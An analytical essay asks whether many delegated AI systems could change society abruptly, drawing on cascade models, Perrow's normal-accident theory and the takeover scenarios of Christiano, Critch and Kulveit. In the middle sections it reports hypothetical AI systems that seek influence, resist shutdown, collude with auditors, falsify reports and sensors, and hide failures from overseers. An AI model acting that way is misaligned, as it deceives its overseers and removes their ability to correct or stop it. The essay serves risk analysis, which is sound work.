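# Could AI systems that each run their own part of society change it abruptly, and could we see it coming?

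## What the claim says and what would make a change abrupt

A delegated system is an automated system that people have given a goal and the authority to act in one area, such as trading a fund or setting flat rents. Banks, landlords, power companies and software firms run many of these systems, each with its own task and owner. Some are AI agents, which take actions over many steps, such as running software or placing orders. Others are automatic controls of a kind engineers have used for decades. The claim is that as these systems multiply and gain authority, they could together change society faster than people can respond, even if each does roughly what its owner asked.

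Four links make up the claim:

1. People delegate tasks to automated systems.
2. The systems gain information and authority.
3. Their actions become coupled, so that what one system does quickly changes the conditions in which others act.
4. The whole then changes faster than people can respond.

Each step in the claim can be true while the next is false. A program may assess loans but have little authority because a clerk still signs every one. A thermostat has full authority over a boiler but hardly affects the house next door. Closely coupled machines can black out a region for an afternoon without lasting change to society. Even extensive evidence that institutions are delegating more work is therefore not yet evidence of abrupt change.

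Competition is the usual explanation for why people would delegate more and check less. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) argue in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that AI systems will not need to plot for influence if people hand it over. Once the systems work faster and more cheaply than people, a company, government or army that keeps paying for human checks may lose to a rival that does not. This argument depends on incentives, which differ between fields. A fund gains by acting a second earlier, while a hospital that skips a check may be taken to court over the result. The handover has begun in retail trading. Wang and Saxena (2026) note in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* that by September 2026 the US broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts in which AI agents trade.

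The better-known worry about AI is that one system rapidly becomes far more intelligent than people, pursues a goal they did not intend and seizes power. In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano writes that failure will probably not take this form. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (Whittlestone and Clarke, 2022) suggests that a slower takeover by many systems may be more plausible, one that people do not quite notice until society depends on AI almost entirely. The four links require no secret plan and no system that outdoes all the others. An extreme version of this idea is Andrew Critch's "production web", an imagined network of automated companies that trade with one another and no longer need people. Testing a single model for hostile aims might expose one that is scheming, but it would not reveal the harm that a thousand programs do only in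 combination, and switching off one of them would change little.

### Proxy objectives, coupling, correlated failure and cascades

A proxy objective is a measurable target that stands in for what a system's owners want. If a call centre pays its staff for short calls, some of them will hang up on difficult callers. The average call gets shorter, but callers get less help. Whittlestone and Clarke imagine the same problem in law enforcement, where AI systems meant to make a community safer instead raise the *reported* sense of safety by driving down complaints and hiding failures. A bad proxy causes harm and also makes people slower to notice it, because the system improves the figures they watch.

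Coupling is the degree to which one system's actions quickly change the conditions in which others act. Cars that follow each other closely on a motorway are tightly coupled because when one driver brakes, the next must brake at once. A gap of a hundred metres loosens the coupling, since the driver behind has time to see what is happening.

Correlated failure means that many systems fail at once because they share a design, a data source or a trigger, even if none of them affects the others. Whittlestone and Clarke give the example of many driverless cars crashing at the same time because their vision systems fail in the same extreme weather. AI systems may be especially prone to correlated failure because a few models serve many users. Wang and Saxena cite a measurement from a prediction market in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

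In a cascade, by contrast, each failure or reaction causes further ones. A few shoppers hear that rice is running short and buy extra, which empties the shelf. Other shoppers see the empty shelf and buy extra elsewhere. Correlated failures and cascades often occur together, but they need different remedies. Having a variety of boilers on the street would help prevent them from all failing at once, while a limit of two bags per customer would help keep the first worried shoppers from emptying the shelf.

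### Three durations

A change is abrupt when its main part happens before the responsible institutions can notice it, decide what to do and act. Whether a change is abrupt therefore depends on how long the event takes to unfold, how long the technology takes to spread from first working version to ordinary use (its diffusion), and how long the institutions take to respond.

Whether a change is abrupt depends on how quickly the institution facing it can respond. On a power grid, automatic switching finishes within about a minute, and human operators usually complete their actions within an hour (Dobson and Carreras, 2010, *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events*). A disturbance is therefore abrupt for the operators if it spreads across the network in ten minutes, but not if it builds up over a day. Legislatures respond much more slowly. Bengio and colleagues point out that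 societies took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change. If a parliament needs ten years to respond, a transformation that takes five is abrupt for it, even though the people living through the change would not call it sudden.

Diffusion matters less directly, by determining how much of society a failure can reach and how long people have had to prepare for one. A technology that spreads slowly can still fail quickly. Countries took decades to build their power grids, but a grid can collapse in minutes. Fast diffusion can itself be the abrupt change, if a technology takes over a kind of work before schools, courts or unions have adjusted. One reason to expect this of AI, according to Whittlestone and Clarke, is that people can copy and distribute an algorithm at once, unlike a steam engine. But fast copying does not mean that organisations will rearrange their work around the copies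 as quickly.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also concludes that institutions would be too slow, but for a different reason. It argues that if AI greatly accelerates technical progress, the world will have to settle large questions much faster than human institutions can, with no time for long deliberation or trial and error. This argument depends mostly on the premise about acceleration and doesn't require a cascade.

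Response times can also get shorter. Bengio and colleagues propose rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches set levels of capability, so people would decide how to respond in advance, under less pressure. Early-warning signals, which are statistical changes in a system's behaviour that can precede a sudden shift, would help people notice the shift sooner.

Speed and permanence are separate properties. The blackout of August 2003 spread quickly across much of northeastern America but was over within days. The consolidation of the American railways was slow but lasting. Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, recounts how hundreds of companies began merging around the middle of the nineteenth century, how only four were left by 1910, and how the survivors arranged the national economy around a few centres. The strong form of the claim requires a change that is both fast and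 hard to undo. Examples of fast failures and of slow dependence do not establish this unless something connects the two.

### A simple model of cascades

Suppose that one failure causes *m* further failures on average, that each of those causes *m* more, and so on. The expected number of failures is then 1 at the start, *m* in the next stage, *m*² in the stage after it. If *m* is below 1, these numbers shrink and have a finite sum:

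1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … = 1/(1 − *m*)

The expected total is 2 for *m* = 0.5, 10 for *m* = 0.9 and 100 for *m* = 0.99. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* uses the same formula for disease outbreaks, with *m* as the number of people whom one patient infects. The total rises steeply as *m* approaches 1. Raising *m* by 10%, from 0.9 to 0.99, multiplies the expected total by ten. A modest tightening of the coupling between systems can therefore have a very large effect if they were already close to the threshold at *m* = 1.

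If each failure causes more than one further failure on average, the expected total has no finite limit. Failures then often grow exponentially until they have spread through the whole system or something stops them, as Dobson, Wierzbicki and colleagues (2006) explain in *An estimator of propagation of cascading failure*. On a power grid, operators or automatic devices may cut off some customers to relieve the rest, which is called load shedding, or the network may split into islands that can supply themselves. The 2003 blackout stopped after several hundred high-voltage lines had tripped, well short of the whole interconnected grid.

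A cascade with *m* above 1 can still die out by chance. In the disease model, the probability of this is 1/*m*ⁿ, where *n* is the number of initial cases. At *m* = 1.25, an outbreak that starts with one case dies out four times in five, and one that starts with ten cases dies out only about one time in ten. A few harmless incidents are therefore weak evidence that a system is below the threshold. Correlated failure increases *n*, the number of initial failures. Below the threshold, *n* simultaneous failures lead to an expected total of *n*/(1 − *m*), so if fifty identical devices fail together at *m* = 0.9, the expected total is 500 failures.

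When several systems affect one another, a single *m* is not enough. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) replaces it with a matrix that lists how many failures of its own type and of every other type each failure causes on average. The matrix's largest eigenvalue then serves as *m*. For example, suppose each failure in a power grid or a telephone network causes an average of 0.6 further failures in its own network and 0.5 in the other. Either network examined alone would have an *m* of 0.6 and an expected total of 2.5 failures. Together they have an *m* of 1.1, so a cascade can keep growing. This is the clearest sense in which systems that are each safe at their own task could be unsafe as a group.

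Dobson and Carreras measured *m* on a real grid, using 8,864 line outages that one North American utility recorded over ten years. They grouped the outages into cascades and stages by timing alone, then divided the number in each stage by the number in the stage before. *m* was 0.18 at the first step, 0.38 at the second and 0.52 at the third, then levelled off at roughly 0.75. The overall average was 0.29. Most cascades stopped at once, but those that continued became harder to stop, and the longest ran through 110 stages. A constant *m* is therefore a simplification, and an average drawn mostly from short cascades understates how readily long ones spread. The study did not account for what caused the outages, so part of the rise in *m* may come from storms that hit several lines in turn. According to their analysis, the best place to interrupt a long cascade is in its early stages, when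 people have had the least time to respond.

Utilities in the United States must report such outages, so researchers can estimate *m* for a grid. No one has yet measured it for delegated systems across a whole society.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The model counts failures but does not explain why they spread. *Accidents, Normal*, by the sociologist Charles Perrow, summarises a theory about this that he developed after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The theory holds that interactive complexity and tight coupling make a system prone to a certain kind of accident. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot readily understand. Tight coupling means that the system has no slack, because processes cannot wait, their sequence is fixed and substitutes are few.

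Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow's 1984 book, retells an everyday case in which someone misses a job interview because of a broken coffee pot, keys locked indoors, a neighbour's car that is out of action and a bus strike. Each mishap was trivial and had a backup. The accident at Three Mile Island involved four failures, three of which had happened before. Operators could have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and more than half of the core melted.

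A system can have one of these properties without the other. A dam is tightly coupled, but its workings are simple enough to follow. A university is full of unexpected interactions but has plenty of slack; for example, another teacher can take over a class. Only systems that are both complex and tightly coupled have what Perrow calls normal accidents, where "normal" means inherent in the system, not frequent. He does not count Chernobyl and Fukushima as normal accidents, because managers had failed to take safety seriously. He attributes the 2008 financial crisis to ignored warnings and fraud, whose effects then spread through tight coupling. A large, fast disaster may therefore result more from ordinary negligence than from unforeseeable interactions.

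Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, find the theory too pessimistic. They accept that backups add complexity and can cause accidents themselves. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant. But designers can also simplify a system or decouple its parts, as air traffic control does by keeping aircraft well apart and dividing the sky into sectors. Perrow also recommends such redesign for some systems, and says that almost all systems that began as complex and tightly coupled have since become looser. The remaining dispute is largely about the efficiency lost by adding slack, since efficiency is often the reason for automating.

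Perrow wrote about failures, but Dulac and colleagues add that accidents can also happen when every component works and the components interact in an unsafe way. This brings the theory closer to delegated systems. However, Perrow himself observed that catastrophes are hard to produce. After the Bhopal gas leak of 1984, which killed thousands of people in India, the US government counted 17 releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly. The other necessary conditions, such as the wind and a crowded neighbourhood, did not coincide in any of them.

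### Questions for each case

Markets, power grids, pricing software and AI research differ so much that a comparison needs the same questions each time.

- What did people delegate, and to what kind of system? A relay that disconnects a power line can show how fast coupled machines act. It cannot show that AI agents will gain wider authority.
- How fast did the effect come, set against the time that the responsible institution needed to respond?
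- What warning existed beforehand, and did it reach anyone who could have acted on it?
- How far did the effect spread: within one firm, through a sector, or into other parts of society?
- Did anyone reverse it, and if so, how long did that take and what did it leave behind?

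## Automated companies that trade with one another: the scenarios of Christiano and Critch

Nobody has seen a society lose control of its automated systems, so much of the argument that one could rests on invented scenarios. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano described how a society that runs on AI might gradually go off course and then break down. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who once worked as an algorithmic stock trader, followed in 2021 with a scenario in which a network of automated companies grows beyond its owners' control. Such scenarios can show that a sequence of events is coherent, but its likelihood depends on the individual steps, and no evidence supports several of them.

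### Drift towards what people can measure

In Part I of his essay, Christiano argues that machine learning will widen the gap between tasks whose results can be measured quickly and tasks whose results can't, because it improves a system by trying many variations and keeping those that score well. For example, a campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, because it can soon measure whether Bob has changed his mind. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder, because success can't be measured quickly and trial and error is therefore of little use. Christiano likewise argues that it will become much easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their real control over resources.

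The proxy objectives work at first, because a company that pursues profit mostly does so by selling people things they want. Later it makes more profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Its shareholders grow richer, but when they try to use their money to change something, their advisers manipulate them into believing that they have succeeded. For a while people notice such problems, improve the measures and ban the worst abuses. But as the economy becomes more complicated, people can no longer find the right fixes unaided, so they hand that job to more systems with measurable targets. A country that stops this process falls behind its rivals.

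In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano gave a reason to expect this growing complexity. Each AI system would have deep expertise in its own domain, drawn from far more data than any person has seen. Today, people who deploy such a system often have to understand its domain well, but AI could take over that work too.

No single event marks the point where things go wrong. People do get richer for a time, and informed observers disagree about whether the situation is good or bad. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". The phrase suggests a slow decline, but he added in the comments beneath the essay that the period could look brief to an onlooker, with machines taking over by force perhaps a year or so later. Even the gentle half of his scenario could therefore be abrupt by the definition used here, because it could move too fast for a parliament to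 respond.

In the same discussion, the researcher Tobias Baumann objected that organisations have always chased what is easy to measure, and that advanced AI might make the problem better or worse. Christiano replied that he was describing the likely effect of current methods rather than a necessary feature of AI. Those methods amount to trying many things and doing more of what works. Part I therefore depends on AI remaining better at measurable goals than at hard-to-measure ones.

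### Influence-seeking systems and the failure nobody can undo

Part II adds systems that seek influence, meaning control over money, machines or armies. They can arise without anyone designing them, because training keeps whatever behaviour scores well. A system that seeks influence has a reason to score well, since people give more work and authority to systems that perform well. Its results may therefore look the same as those of a system that simply does its job.

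Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. They could be common, because influence is useful for a wide range of goals. But training changes a system in small steps, so the system might acquire roughly the right aims before it is capable enough to benefit from seeking influence. Stricter tests do not settle the question, since a system that wants influence will also try to pass them.

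As long as people can recover from a collapse, influence-seeking systems mostly behave well, providing useful services and sensible advice. Occasionally one fails badly. An automated company might disappear with the money, or a law-enforcement system might seize resources and resist being switched off. Over time, society comes to depend so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. From then on, an influence-seeking system may gain more from the aftermath of a collapse than from continuing to behave well.

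The collapse begins with a local shock, such as a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack. A few systems meet conditions unlike those in their training and fail. Their failures enlarge the shock, which pushes more systems into unfamiliar conditions, and frightened people make mistakes of their own. In the simple cascade model, the shared weakness increases the number of initial failures, *n*, while dependence on automation increases the number of further failures each one causes, *m*. The aftermath differs from that of Perrow's normal accidents because powerful systems still seek influence and people cannot get rid of them. Christiano also describes a quiet version, in which military leaders issue an order, find that it has no effect, and run into the same problem when they try to respond.

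In the comments on Christiano's essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned the change of incentives. He argued that the most influential systems also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they have reason to police one another. He compared them to world leaders, who could cause chaos if they all launched coups at once but have no way to arrange it. Another researcher, Wei Dai, replied that many Chinese military commanders became warlords in the same period without close coordination. Ngo thought acting together would be difficult for systems as powerful as companies but fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries.

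When Ngo later reread the essay, he thought it described the cascade too vaguely to distinguish shocks that society could survive from those it could not, and he lowered his confidence in the scenario. The complaint is fair, because Christiano does not say which sectors must fail, how many systems must fail with them, or how strongly one failure would cause the next. Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, and he did not present this scenario as the most likely future. In an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021), he guessed that failure to make AI do what people intend lowers the expected value of the future by 10% or 20%, which already accounts for the chance that people succeed.

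### Why the medium-sized warnings might never come

People who see the danger may still put off expensive precautions until something goes clearly wrong. Christiano points out that if people are good at stopping small failures, they "may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all". The next failure they see could then be one they cannot recover from.

Outages in the North American power grid illustrate one way this could happen. In the outages that Dobson and Carreras studied, cascades became harder to stop the longer they ran. If operators had stopped every cascade after its first step, ten years of records would not have shown this.

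Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), posted a week after Critch's story, describes a second way. An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory's software colludes with the auditors to report strong results for a quarter that brought in no revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city while corrupting communications to make everything there appear normal. Engineers easily fix these problems by penalising any result that later turns out to be false and adding more cameras, satellites and audits. The systems learn to avoid anything that someone would eventually report as a problem.

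For a long time this makes people safer. But the systems now aim for an absence of reported trouble, and machines build the sensors, run the networks and audit the auditors. People can no longer check whether a factory makes widgets or weapons without relying on another machine. Some AI auditors always report no problem, while others, trained to be sceptical, always report one but cannot demonstrate it in terms people understand. Eventually the machines take control of the sensors, and the reports still show no trouble. Christiano thought a messier story was more likely, because this one assumes a more competent society and a somewhat harder alignment problem than he expected.

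The argument about missing warnings applies only to repairs that remove a fault's symptoms and leave its cause. Repairs that remove the cause prevent large failures as well as small ones. We can't tell from a falling number of incidents which kind people have been making. This also makes the scenario hard to refute, because we would expect few incidents both in Christiano's scenario and if the systems were safe. Past accidents suggest a more ordinary problem, which is that warnings don't always prevent an accident. Earlier failures had given warning before Three Mile Island, and the accident still happened.

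### The production web

Christiano's essay leaves the economy mostly in the background. Critch fills it in. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells several stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine causes it. "Multipolar" here means that many powerful actors use AI, instead of one that dominates the rest. The main story, the production web, runs as follows:

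1. Software firms sell "management assistants" that read a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them.
2. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so their competitors' choice becomes theirs too. The software replaces managers at every level, including some chief executives.
3. The most automated companies negotiate fastest and begin to trade among themselves. They include firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, along with "precision manufacturing" firms whose robots can build almost anything. Together they can operate without supplies from anyone else. One of them develops software that can do engineering work, including upgrades to the management assistants.
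4. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most of these companies, who receive generous retirement packages. Goods become very cheap.
5. Banks run by people are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the paper trail. Competition law offers little help, because it looks for harm to consumers and consumers are enjoying low prices.
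6. Even board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are pursuing the wrong ends, their facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs.
7. The companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines do not.

In a revised version of this story in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), competition pushes each company to automate its own work and also pushes automated companies to prefer one another as partners. A company that can settle a contract in a second will tend to avoid a supplier that takes days. Each company that automates therefore makes being slow a greater disadvantage for the companies around it. In this way, separate decisions by separate owners could produce a network of automated companies that trade with one another.

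Critch and Russell compare the resulting dependence to that of ants that feed on acacia trees. The ants eventually lose the ability to digest other food and protect the trees. In the revised story, things turn harmful so gradually that the characters have trouble noticing, and the ending is less certain. People must decide together when and how to physically stop the companies. At best, a shutdown brings decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. At worst, people lose a war against the companies or die before they can organise a defence.

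### The flash economy

Critch also wrote a version that takes little more than a year. Its companies are decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), programs that hold money and make deals under rules written in code. A fictional company called CoinMart wants people to use its new currency, GasCoin, and publishes free software for automated bargaining. The timetable in Critch's post is specific:

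| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | CoinMart launches GasCoin and releases the bargaining software. |
| Day 30 | Five DAOs are operating. Most learn within a week that better bargaining software would earn them more, and buy computing power to develop it. |
| Day 60 | There are dozens of DAOs. |
| Day 90 | Many can predict how human institutions will behave, including the stock market. Some run AI research programmes. One has set up anonymous news sites. |
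| Days 90–100 | The sites begin leaking true information that makes companies more willing to deal with DAOs. |
| Day 150 | DAOs have business arrangements with almost every major company. |
| By month 6 | Mining, construction and robotics companies are building large, well-defended facilities for them. |
| Months 6–12 | A DAO that has grown rich on the stock market builds free homes, at first 10,000 a day and later 100,000. |
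| Start of year 2 | DAOs broker the removal of all nuclear weapons, sending armed drones to persuade some leaders. Three DAOs then begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. |

Governments respond slowly because the change looks like good news. People receive free houses and cars, and some religious leaders call the DAOs a miracle. Only well-connected executives and intelligence agencies see how much of the economy the DAOs influence. As in the slower versions, people understand the danger only when they can no longer stop it.

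In the last and most extreme stage, each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more every day until it runs out of materials. If none ran out, the number of factories would grow sixfold each day, and one factory would become about 60 million within ten days. Critch takes no position on how fast the events in the story could happen in reality.

### Why the order of steps does not matter

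Critch tells several versions of the production web story, all with the same ending, to show what they have in common. In the second, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In the third, banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then relax the rules to attract business and their economies boom, so stricter countries must relax theirs or lose significance.

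Critch calls such a pattern a robust agent-agnostic process. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the people at the front and back can swap places without changing where the group ends up. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the idea, explained that the roles in a market and its structure, such as whether it has monopolies or unions, can explain the outcome better than the decisions of particular firms.

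In the production web, competitive pressure to produce persists however automation proceeds. Once software replaces a company's managers, its engineers become the slow part, which gives the company a reason to replace them too, and the same happens if the engineers are replaced first. It also makes little difference whether automated banks displace human ones or the human ones automate, as long as someone handles the money at machine speed. Critch compares this pressure to a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from a course, as a thermostat does with temperature.

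Fixing or closing one company would achieve little if a competitor took over its contracts. Similarly, it might be easier to turn the whole group away from the restaurant than to persuade one member to stay behind. Critch therefore wants measures that reduce competitive pressure or help companies cooperate, as well as work on individual systems. He also notes that such processes can be good. Competition among private regulators to find better ways of supervising AI might be an example.

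However, the three variations are weak evidence of robustness, because Critch chose the same ending for each. Showing that a real process is robust would require cases in which somebody interfered with it and it returned to its course. Banks, airlines and drug companies all compete under rules that slow them down, but Critch simply assumes in the third version that rules for automated companies would fail.

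The concept applies to war as well as trade. In Critch's "flash war", two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons, and each threatens to answer an attack with annihilation. In one version, the machines retaliate automatically, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. In the other, human officers have public orders to retaliate, and the malfunction gives them false information. Both versions end the same way because both depend on countries deterring threats with threats. Better sensors or less distrust would reduce the risk. Human involvement may also matter more than the second version suggests. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a missile alarm to be false and did not report it as an attack.

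### Whether the story needs an alignment failure

In the discussion beneath Critch's post, Christiano asked why the companies would ever stop serving their owners. A company run by aligned AI systems, meaning systems that try to do what their owners want, could also automate fully, trade with the other automated companies and produce as efficiently as possible. It would then use the proceeds as its shareholders wished, and they would want to stay alive. An aligned chief executive would warn the board about what was happening and, if oxygen ran short, would work as hard to secure it as rival companies worked to secure steel. Competition explains why companies produce a great deal, but not why their output would stop benefiting anyone.

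Critch replied that the board would give up control. In his scenario, the automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that its decisions match what the members want, but the meetings slow the company down. The chief executive may warn that its decisions will match the members' wishes less closely without the meetings, but the board tells it to go ahead without them because other boards have done the same. Every board would prefer that they all slow down, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch added that alignment is a matter of degree and that small shortfalls compound, just as 0.9999 raised to the power of a million is practically zero.

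Suppose a system makes a million decisions, each with a 99.99% chance of being what its owner wants. On average, it will make about a hundred wrong ones. Such errors are routine for a business if they are scattered and people can correct them, but they matter greatly if even one is irreversible or if they all push in the same direction.

Christiano disputed that the systems Critch described were aligned. He considered a system that keeps its owner content with each decision while moving further from what the owner really wants to be a central example of misalignment. He also doubted that concern for people would put a company at much of a disadvantage. Suppose owners on average reinvest 99% of their income, while one reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human welfare. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share reinvested, then by the time the whole economy has grown 10,000-fold,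 the more generous owner's wealth has grown 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900-fold, and that owner still has about 70% of their original share of the economy. Christiano's own rough figure was half, which is also a slow loss over that much growth.

By the end Critch was describing a web that is misaligned as a whole, though each of its parts is aligned well enough for people to leave it running. He thereby concedes part of Christiano's point, since the production web requires systems that fall short of what their owners want. But it only requires owners to tolerate the shortfall under pressure, and the systems need not be hostile or even badly made. The two differ over how much work supervision will take. Better rules could make every company check its systems if a small team can check one in a couple of days. But if checking takes a large part of the effort that went into building the system,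 rules will not be enough and the technical problem comes first.

The flash war is a clearer route to disaster without misalignment. One commenter imagined AI advisers that serve their governments loyally but overestimate their own skill. They recommend automatic commitments to retaliate, and these commitments conflict and start a war that moves too fast for anyone to intervene. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, thought it implausible that governments would delegate so completely and irreversibly to systems that were bad at forecasting such a war.

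Critch later gave a different reason why owners would let this happen. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) argued that an increasingly powerful fraction of people would be content with human extinction. If so, extinction could follow even if the systems were perfectly aligned with their owners. For this reason he put the chance of extinction after a gradual handover of industry at 50%. He added a 35% chance that people lose control of an early, very capable AI system and die out as a result, making 85% in all by 2050. A commenter replied that people who strongly oppose human extinction hold most economic and political power. In 2021, Critch had put the chance of extinction this century through a race between cultures to give up control of their technology at 10% or more. None of these estimates rests on data about companies that have already automated.

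### Who controls military force

Readers of these stories can miss the role of force. Shulman raised this in 2019 in the comments on Christiano's essay. He argued that by the time people lose control, any effective army would consist of robots, and that the outcome would be permanent because AI systems would control those armies or create new ones, leaving people unable to win a fight. Christiano agreed that robot armies were important to Part II. He had left them in the background because he thought the decisive mistakes would come earlier, and because a focus on killer robots leads people to underestimate subtler failures.

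The same question applies to Critch's stories, where he often explains in a single phrase why nobody can shut the companies down. Their facilities are "well-defended", or governments could close them only by starting a civil war. Neither phrase explains how a construction firm gets weapons that can hold off a state. In the flash economy, armed drones appear outside leaders' homes at the start of the second year, but the timetable has no step in which DAOs obtain them.

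Shulman made the point again in a comment on Critch's post. He argued that the United States and its allies, together with China, have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much less serious reasons than imminent extinction. If their AI advisers were honest about the danger, these governments would be few enough to reach an agreement and rich enough to pay for caution while staying ahead of smaller rivals. He compared this to avoiding nuclear war, which serves each leader's own survival, rather than to climate policy, where each country can gain by leaving the cost to others. He acknowledged that the balance could change if AI gave small firms or countries weapons to match those of the great powers before anyone stopped them.

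### What a faster story has to assume

The slow version of the production web requires people to fail to stop it for years. Companies multiply in full view, some citizens demand a shutdown, and governments have repeated opportunities to agree on one. A commenter on Critch's post noted that such prolonged failure has no exact historical parallel, although the response to Covid and the years before the Second World War come close. The fast version requires much less failure, because if the decisive change takes a few months, governments can miss it through ordinary delay.

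But the speed has to come from somewhere. The flash economy asks less of human folly and much more of technology, since the DAOs must master bargaining, research, robotics and mass construction within a year. Evidence that governments coordinate badly therefore supports the slow version more than the fast one. Several other steps in the scenarios are also premises, for which neither Christiano nor Critch offers evidence:

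- Training produces influence-seeking systems often enough to matter, and they start to fail together when it suits them.
- Companies that automate slowly go out of business. A commenter observed that large firms can remain inefficient for a long time and that customers may resist the change.
- Automated companies can supply one another with everything they need. The "precision manufacturing" firms have to cover whatever the other industries cannot make, including the chips on which all the software runs.
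- Governments either lose command of their armed forces or fail to use them in time.
- Robots can build the necessary mines, power plants and factories within months.

The physical build-out is the least supported of these. Within six months of the first house, one DAO in the flash economy is building houses at ten times what Critch gives as the world's previous rate of urban construction. His main precedent for this speed is a human record of 3.5 hours for building a single house. That record doesn't include the time needed to acquire land, make cement and connect water and power for 100,000 houses a day. He offers no precedent for factories that assemble themselves in six hours and then produce five more a day. Faster software could shorten the design work and the negotiations, but the builders would still have to wait for raw materials to be mined.

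In Christiano's 2021 story, machines also build factories, power plants and chip plants, but at a less extreme pace. He guessed that it would take between 3 and 30 years to go from a "kind-of-weird world" to one changing too fast for people to follow. The story falls near the three-year end of that range, which he said felt a bit fast.

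## Whether people would lose influence gradually or through a sudden break

Critch's automated companies become dangerous once they no longer need human workers or customers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies the same idea to society as a whole, arguing that people could lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. This could happen without a jump in AI capabilities and, as in the drift Christiano describes in Part I of his essay, without any AI system seeking power. The loss could still be permanent, leaving people unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps struggling even to feed themselves.

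### Why institutions serve people at all

People influence institutions openly when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. They also have influence because institutions need them. A government that wants tax revenue has a reason to keep its population healthy and educated, even if it never holds an election. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more, and that we overlook it because we have never seen a society without it.

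Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. The economy therefore consists mostly of people making things for other people. If AI did the work, most households would lose their wages and, with them, their influence over what companies produce. Culture has also depended on people, because ideas needed human minds to carry them. An ideology that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss could keep such an ideology in circulation without many believers.

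Losing influence in one area can speed up its loss in the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and on changing public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. Restoring what people lost in one area can also weaken their influence in another. If a government taxed AI profits and paid every citizen an income, households would have money again, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

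### The state without its citizens' taxes, work and soldiers

Rentier states live on oil or other natural wealth and rely much less than most governments on taxes from their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues take them as a preview of states that depend less on their citizens because of AI. Rulers of rentier states can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments should tax AI early, before they lose the incentive to look after their people. Its claim that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty goes too far. Both governments provide generously for citizens while giving them little say, so these countries are better evidence for a loss of influence than for a loss of welfare. Norway was a democracy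 before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that it matters whether democracy comes before the oil wealth.

States have also needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers to compete, which gave rulers a reason to fund schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues point to South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and democracy followed about two generations later. Automation weakens rulers' reason to provide schooling and rights. It also removes the official who can interpret a rule leniently or object to it. Rulers may welcome the change, since software they control does not take bribes or build its own following. Citizens may welcome it too, because services improve and crime falls.

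Police officers and soldiers are a population's last resort against its government, because they belong to that population and can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Forethought makes the same point about dictators, who today need supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings. An army and police force of loyal machines would end that need, and better surveillance could stop a protest before it grew. Such an army might also make coups easier, because anyone who took over its software, through a hidden backdoor or a cyberattack, would control the weapons too. This could happen overnight, even if the government had taken twenty years to automate its army.

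States that refuse to automate may fall behind rivals that automate, so Kulveit and colleagues expect automation to continue even where leaders dislike it. Elections could carry on throughout. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper on liability for AI agents, counters that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues do not dispute that people may keep these rights, but they doubt that a vote would achieve much if AI systems advised the politicians, drafted the laws and carried them out.

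Usefulness is not the only thing that protects people, however. A reader of Kulveit's later post on the debate asked why modern economies support so many people who contribute nothing to them. Another replied that people who do contribute care about relatives who cannot. Pensioners, for example, are expensive to support, but workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how much protection people would keep if they were no longer useful.

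### How a slow cause can end in a sudden collapse

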